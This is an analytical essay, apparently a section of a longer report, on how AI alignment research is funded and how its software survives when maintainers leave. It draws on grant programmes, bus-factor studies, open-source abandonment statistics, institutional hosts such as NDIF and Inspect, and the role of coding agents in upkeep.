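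UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set the deadline for 10 September 2025 and planned final decisions for 5 to 19 November, eight to ten weeks later. For four of those weeks, shortlisted applicants improved their proposals with a member of the institute. Anyone who needed money at another time of year had to wait for the next round, which the announcement promised for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had planned around the summer round would have needed another funder at short notice.

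Small grants have become quicker to get. Manifund says that some AI safety funders still take months, while others confirm within days. Newer options include a $1 million round for small projects, with three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers, and a programme in which Leo Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 each.

| Source of money | Size of grant | Timing | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
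| Manifund regrants | $5,000–50,000 | Under a week when necessary | Early-stage projects |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | Always open; no response time promised | New people, organisations and projects |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies; $15–25 million in the first round | Rounds about every three months | Mainly work on how advanced AI develops |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–1 million | Closed | Alignment research from many disciplines |

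Donors expect much more money to come from people who have become rich through AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. It expects that there will then be a shortage of organisations that can use the money, so it wants to fund new ones.

That plan does little for a finding or a library that already exists. The Transformative AI Fund accepts established organisations if they have a new project, and Gao asks for "unusual ambitious ideas". The institute scored its applicants partly on innovation. These criteria don't exclude follow-up work. One project the institute highlighted, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will run a larger-scale test of a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop. But an applicant who wants to repeat someone else's experiment, or fix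 bugs for a year, has to argue against the stated preference for something new.

Some maintenance and follow-up work gets funded, usually because one person with a budget supports it. In April 2026 Manifund recorded regrants of $100,000 and $50,000 to Lyptus Research as bridge funding, meant to last until longer-term support arrives. It also lists $20,000 for Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for AI models, and $100,000 under the title "Keep Apart Research Going". TransformerLens received its one-year stipend, and later two months of bridge funding, in the same way.

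The Long-Term Future Fund had also paid for both kinds of work. It gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn finished forum posts on steering language models into academic papers. It gave another $99,330 for a year's upkeep of about fifteen websites and other projects that help people get into AI safety. Two of the three managers who examined the second application closely weren't convinced that it met the bar for funding. It passed a vote because the fund tended to approve applications when one manager was very enthusiastic and the others were neutral.

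Even the annual survey of the field has depended on donations. Its reviewers wrote the first edition unpaid and failed to get funding for it afterwards. They sought funding for the second on a public Manifund page, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (2024), where a donor later added $10,000 to cover part of the third.

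## How dependence on one person stops work, and what has reduced it

A project with a year of funding left can still stop because the only person who understands it takes another job. Alignment researchers have hardly measured this risk, but software engineers have studied it across tens of thousands of projects. They usually express it as a bus factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall the project.

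### Estimating a bus factor from a project's history

Concern about dependence on one person predates the measurements of it. In 1994 an employee of a US government institute posted a made-up report to Python's mailing list that the language's creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

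Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, retell this story and describe a way to calculate the number. Their method uses the project's history in Git, a program that records who changed which file and when. It gives each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number made by everyone else. A developer counts as an author of the file if the score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file.

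Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it ten times, while Ben changes it five times. Ana scores 5.46 and Ben 3.34, which is only 61% of Ana's score, so Ana counts as the sole author. If Ben makes 20 changes instead, he scores 5.80 and Ana 5.05, and both count as authors.

The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the bus factor. Of 133 popular GitHub projects, 34% had a bus factor of one and 31% had a factor of two. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

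The estimate depends heavily on which files it includes. For Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers, it was 250 with the thousands of installation recipes and 2 without them. The formula also gives heavy weight to whoever created a file, so it can count people who left long ago.

Avelino and colleagues asked the developers about the results. Developers in 49 of 62 projects agreed at least partly with the list of main developers, but those in only 30 agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Developers in 27 projects disagreed, usually because they expected somebody else to take over.

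### How often somebody else takes over

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects. All the core developers had left 315 of them at some point, and 128 of these (41%) were rescued by new core developers, usually just one. Nearly two-thirds of the rescues came within a year.

That 41% is probably too optimistic for a small research library. The researchers counted a developer as gone only if somebody changed the code at least a year after that developer's last change. If a project's only developer left and nobody changed the code again, the project didn't count as having lost anyone. The researchers also excluded projects whose descriptions said they were unmaintained.

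In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular, and counted a developer as gone after a year without a change. By that measure, almost 90% of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those gained a new core developer. Some of the missing developers may have come back, since the paper cites earlier work in which developers who left had a 35–55% chance of returning. Even so, 27% seems a better guess than 41% for a library with one maintainer and few users.

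A departure isn't always the cause when a project stops. Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, started from the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub, wrote to the developers of those that seemed unmaintained, and read their project descriptions. This gave them reasons for 104 failures, a few of which had more than one:

| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor replaced it | 27 |
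| Nobody needed it any longer | 20 |
| The main developer had no time | 18 |
| The main developer lost interest | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code had become too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Conflicts, legal problems or a takeover by a company | 6 |

Lack of time or interest accounts for about a third of these reasons. A new maintainer might have saved those projects, but could have done little for the 47 that had lost out to a competitor or become obsolete. ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm that its own author helped to supersede, is a similar case. Another 17 developers said their projects were finished, and Coelho and Valente didn't count these as failures.

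### Research code

Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, followed 18,247 scientific projects and found that they outlived similar non-scientific ones. Over a 15-year window, code for a single publication stayed active for 3.9 years on average, tools for one field for 6.5 years, and shared scientific infrastructure for 7.4 years. Computer science had the shortest average of any field, at 5.7 years.

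These averages are too long to represent typical research code, because the researchers left out small and inactive repositories. Only 8,547 of the 227,820 machine learning projects in one catalogue were large and active enough to consider.

Tools for testing AI models are a closer comparison with alignment software. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools that test how models cope with hostile or unusual inputs. Only five had any change to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The paper estimated that half of such tools become inactive within 41 months and that 30% are still active after five years. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of tools that detect unfair bias in models became inactive within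 three years.

Six months without activity doesn't prove that nobody would answer a bug report, so these figures overstate abandonment somewhat. But popularity and a large number of contributors didn't guarantee that a tool stayed active. CleverHans, a library for attacking image classifiers, was inactive despite having 108 contributors and more than 6,400 GitHub stars.

### One maintainer or three

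An illustration shows how much a second and third maintainer might help. Suppose that a maintainer stays each year with probability 0.7. The chance that a lone maintainer is still there after three years is

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

If there are three maintainers and each decides independently, the chance that at least one is left is

1 − (1 − 0.34)³ ≈ 0.72

The second figure is too high if one grant pays all three maintainers, because they may all have to leave when it ends. Suppose the grant is renewed each year with probability 0.8, and each maintainer stays with probability 0.875 while it lasts. Each person's chance of staying for a year is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the grant lasts three years with probability only 0.51, and the chance that at least one maintainer remains after three years falls to 0.49. If people left only because the grant ended, having three maintainers would be no safer than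 having one.

| Illustration | Chance of having a maintainer after three years |
|---|---|
| One maintainer | 0.34 |
| Three maintainers who leave independently | 0.72 |
| Three maintainers on one grant | 0.49 |
| One maintainer, replaced after 27% of departures | 0.48 |
| One maintainer, replaced after 80% of departures | 0.83 |

The last two rows assume that a successor, when there is one, takes over immediately. The 27% comes from Nourry and colleagues, and the 80% is what a project might achieve if it prepared for a change of maintainer, though getting from 27% to 80% is hard. On these numbers, a project with one maintainer and a good plan for replacing them is safer than one with three maintainers and no plan, and costs a third as much in salaries.

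People also leave together for reasons other than money. After three of the five parameter decomposition authors moved from Apollo to Goodfire, Apollo probably had few people left who understood the method.

### What leaves with a person

The most obvious loss is labour, which money can replace, but unwritten knowledge is harder to recover. Meyer, for example, never recovered the full list of names that earlier developers had changed in TransformerLens. A research agenda can also lose the record of its rejected definitions and failed experiments. In a 2015 survey by Avelino and colleagues, one developer said that no automatic measure can account for this loss unless all of a project's communication is public.

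Work can also stop when the only person with the necessary permissions leaves. Only an owner can let somebody else accept changes, publish a new release or renew a web address. For their 2019 paper, Avelino and colleagues asked developers who had revived abandoned projects what obstacles they had faced, and 27 answered. Five named access to the main repository, and only lack of time came up more often. Some of the five couldn't get access because the owner was absent. SAELens had a milder version of this problem while its repository remained under Bloom's personal account.

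A researcher's standing with funders doesn't pass to whoever takes over the work. By his fourth grant, Logan Smith had a record with the Long-Term Future Fund, but a successor with the same plan would have had to apply without one. Nanda's support partly solved this problem for Meyer at TransformerLens, but few projects have a founder who can help like this.

Academic credit makes it harder still to attract a successor. *Cycling on the Freeway* (Westner, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in neuroscience, where three widely used packages had a bus factor of one and two had a bus factor of three. Users usually cite the paper that introduced a package, so people who join later get no credit from those citations and have a reason to start a rival package with its own paper. In June 2026, for example, the suggested citation for TransformerLens did not credit Meyer or Larson. Westner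 and colleagues recommend citing the exact version of the software, which credits everyone who worked on it.

A researcher who joins a company may no longer be free to publish, though this varies widely. Olah and Carter kept publishing at Anthropic, while the code for Conjecture's SAE report stayed private. A researcher who expects to take such a job can prevent part of the loss by publishing their code and notes before starting.

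### Overlapping handovers

The best time to find a successor is while the maintainer is still around to answer questions. Larson, who overlapped with Meyer at TransformerLens, called him "an invaluable resource" in finishing version 3.0. Meyer had charged $5,000 to $7,500 a month, so three months of paid overlap at those rates would cost $15,000 to $22,500.

Avelino and colleagues' 2019 results support choosing a successor who already knows the code. In 52% of the rescued projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. When the researchers asked what had helped, 12 of 29 people mentioned friendly and active owners or members, more than mentioned any technical factor. About half had stepped in because they used the software themselves, so the people who report bugs and send fixes are probably the first to consider as successors.

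Handing a project to a stranger works less well. Coelho and Valente found two failed projects whose owners had given them to new developers, and neither newcomer did more than minor work. A user of one project complained that the new owner had never been active on GitHub. This evidence is weak because both cases came from a sample of only failed projects. The researchers also examined 348 projects that had nearly stopped a year earlier, and 35 of those showed signs of recovery. Of the 35, 14 had attracted new core developers and two had moved to new maintainers.

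Documentation makes any handover easier. Avelino and colleagues asked in their 2015 survey what would reduce the impact of losing a main developer, and respondents mentioned documentation in 36 answers, an active community in 15 and automatic tests in 10. These are opinions, but one project in the sample, an extension of Homebrew, had already lost its only main developer and was doing fine. A developer there credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. Tests also help because they record what the software is supposed to do in a form newcomers can run.

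### A university, an institute or a foundation as host

A host can pay a maintainer's salary, own the accounts and hire a replacement. Two tools that alignment researchers use have such a host.

The first is nnsight, which a team at Northeastern University develops. Like TransformerLens, it lets researchers read and change a model's activations. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* that older tools tied each experiment to the code that runs the model, so researchers studying a very large model also had to deal with the engineering. nnsight turns the experiment into a separate graph of operations, with links that read values from the model and write the results back.

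The researcher can save this graph as a file, run it on a local computer, or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and shares them among many users. In one demonstration, three lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to a high value, which made the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Changing one setting sends the same experiment to NDIF.

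This separation also makes upkeep easier to divide. Engineers can change how NDIF spreads a model over its chips without rewriting anyone's experiment. But the experiment refers to parts of the model by name, so it could fail if Hugging Face renamed them.

The NSF, the main US government funder of basic science, announced $9 million for NDIF. According to HigherGov, a website that tracks public contracts and grants, the award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and the government had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The grant pays for the computing service and a national training programme as well as the library, so the total is a poor guide to what upkeep alone would cost. The funding lasts much longer than a typical alignment grant, but it is still temporary.

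Paying a maintainer doesn't by itself raise a project's bus factor. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues thanked Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Bau for their work on nnsight, and Clément Dumas for nnterp, an add-on that makes it easier to find the same points in different models. Circuit-tracer, the library for circuits made of features, had just added an option to run on nnsight. If one or two of these people left, several other projects would be affected.

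The second tool is Inspect, a framework for testing what AI models can do, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another organisation that tests AI systems, built its own platform on top of Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code.

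Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is now a founder at Meridian Labs. Releases were still continuing as of 26 September, the date of the AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). This is probably partly because the institute needs Inspect for its own tests, so it has a reason to keep the tool working whether or not a donor is interested in maintenance. Apollo and METR have such a reason too. But the arrangement is vulnerable because a government can close an institute or change its purpose.

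Developers can also hand a project to a foundation. In 2020, IBM gave the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the five active tools that Owotogbe and colleagues found, to a branch of the Linux Foundation. By 2026 the toolbox had 109 contributors, about as many as CleverHans, which is inactive. Reported problems still took an average of 173 days to close, so users of a hosted project may wait a long time for help.

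Statistics on host institutions weakly support the same conclusion. In the study by Malviya Thakur and colleagues, projects with a core developer who used a US government email address had a 14% lower risk of going inactive, after adjusting for size and other differences. The risk was 8% higher for university addresses, possibly because students and postdocs move on. However, an email address is a crude sign of who pays for a project, and governments may choose to join projects that would have lasted anyway.

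### Freezing the code and writing down what failed

If nobody will maintain the code, the authors can at least leave a copy that runs, as Lucid's developers could have done. This takes hours rather than months. The first step is to record the exact version of every package.

Researchers often leave out basic things that others need to rerun their code. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 380 repositories that accompany studies of prediction models and found that 37.6% listed the packages they needed and only 21.6% gave versions. About 37% included data or a sample of it. Of the 286 repositories that used random numbers, 64% fixed the starting value so that another run would produce the same numbers. A journal or funder could check all of this in a few minutes before accepting a paper or making a final payment.

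Published negative results preserve some of the failed approaches that frozen code leaves out. EleutherAI's post on its unsuccessful attempt to improve CCS is an example. Writing such a post may take a week or two and earns the author little credit, but a funder could make it a condition of the last payment. No good measurement exists of how much time these posts save, but preventing one newcomer from spending three months on a known failure would save more time than it takes to write several of them.

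### Paying a second team

Replication can make a finding less dependent on a few people. A second team has to learn the method to repeat the experiment, and can then continue the work if the first team leaves. This happened with Conjecture's SAE result, which outsiders on Long-Term Future Fund grants extended after its authors had left the company.

Smith received $40,000 for half a year, so ten replications at that rate would cost $400,000. Paying that rate to replicate every forum post would be too expensive, but it would not be for the few results each year that other researchers are about to build on. People remember the SAE case because it succeeded, so it can't show how often paying for replication works.

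Voluntary checking doesn't seem to fill the gap. According to *Position* (2026), users report very few reproducibility problems on the code pages of machine learning papers. Most of the code may work, but it seems at least as likely that few people try to reproduce the results. Paid replications would help show which explanation is right. They would also produce reports of successful replications, which users have little reason to write.

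### Saying that a project is free to take over

A notice takes a few minutes to write. It can invite somebody to take over and point users to a better alternative, which would have helped Lucent's users.

A notice alone is unlikely to produce a successor. In five of the failed projects that Coelho and Valente studied, volunteers offered to join as core developers, and the owners either didn't answer or didn't accept. One owner wanted to see a plan first. People rarely solved this by developing a copy (a fork) instead. The failed projects had a median of 400 forks, but Coelho and Valente found only two that had become popular, one of them made by Google.

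An owner can keep work from stopping when they leave by giving a second person full permissions beforehand, or by moving the project to a shared account with several owners. Sharing permissions carries a security risk because anyone who can publish a release can run code on every user's computer. Choosing a regular contributor early is therefore safer than accepting a volunteer after two years of silence, when the owner may no longer know anyone involved.

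### Coding agents as maintainers and replicators

AI coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, can now do much of the work of maintaining software. They are especially useful for porting, because the new program's output can be compared with the old one's. Lin and colleagues, for example, built interp-engine with help from AI and could check it against existing tools. Larson's planned Claude tool for TransformerLens relies on the same kind of check. An agent can keep working until the numbers match, and a maintainer can confirm the match without reading every line of code.

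Reproducing a paper that came without code is harder. *Paper2Code* (2025) presents a system in which language models write code from a paper's text. Its survey found official code for only 19.5% of the papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences in 2024, but it looked for GitHub addresses only in abstracts, so it missed those given elsewhere. *Position* searched entire papers and still found that code availability was stagnant or declining.

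The Paper2Code researchers also measured how much work it took to make the generated programs run, and tried using a language model to repair them. Agents have improved a great deal since then. But a program that runs can still test something slightly different from the original experiment, and the difference may be impossible to notice without the original code. Agents should therefore be most useful for replicating findings with a clear score, such as the accuracy of CCS on prompts with planted words. They would help less with the polytope lens, because it never had an agreed test of success.

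Agents can also add to a maintainer's work, because somebody has to review what they write, and reviewing was already the bottleneck at TransformerLens in early 2024. If a maintainer spends an hour on each contribution, and agents make contributing so easy that the number rises from 30 a month to 150, reviewing becomes a full-time job. One of the developers who answered Coelho and Valente had already given up because of a flood of mostly trivial requests. Maintainers can limit this work by accepting only changes that come with passing tests and by having another agent do a first review, but somebody still has to decide whether each change belongs in the library.

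Machine-written code also makes the bus factor harder to estimate. Git credits whoever submits a change, even if an agent wrote it and the person barely read it, so a project could appear to have three experts when nobody understands the code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines this problem using a variant of Avelino's method. Understanding the code may matter less if a newcomer can ask an agent to explain it. An agent can do this well for anything visible in the files and the change history, but it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

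Code that belongs to a single paper often no longer needs upkeep, since anyone who needs it later can have an agent rewrite it. It would make little sense, for example, to pay someone to keep ACDC compatible with every new release of TransformerLens when an agent could convert it when somebody needs it.

The argument is weaker for a library that many people share. If 100 teams each ask an agent for their own version and spend five hours checking it, they use 500 hours on work that one maintainer could do once. Their versions may also contain mistakes that are hard to notice, like the wrong constants in Lucent. Two teams that got different results would first have to check whether their versions worked the same way.

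Rewriting code also requires a reliable original to copy. Interp-engine's developers could test it against existing tools only because other people had maintained them. If every project relied on rewriting instead of maintenance, there would be fewer such tools. For some findings, rewriting the code is already not enough. An agent could rebuild all of Watkins's scripts for studying " petertodd" in an afternoon, but it couldn't run them on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI withdrew.
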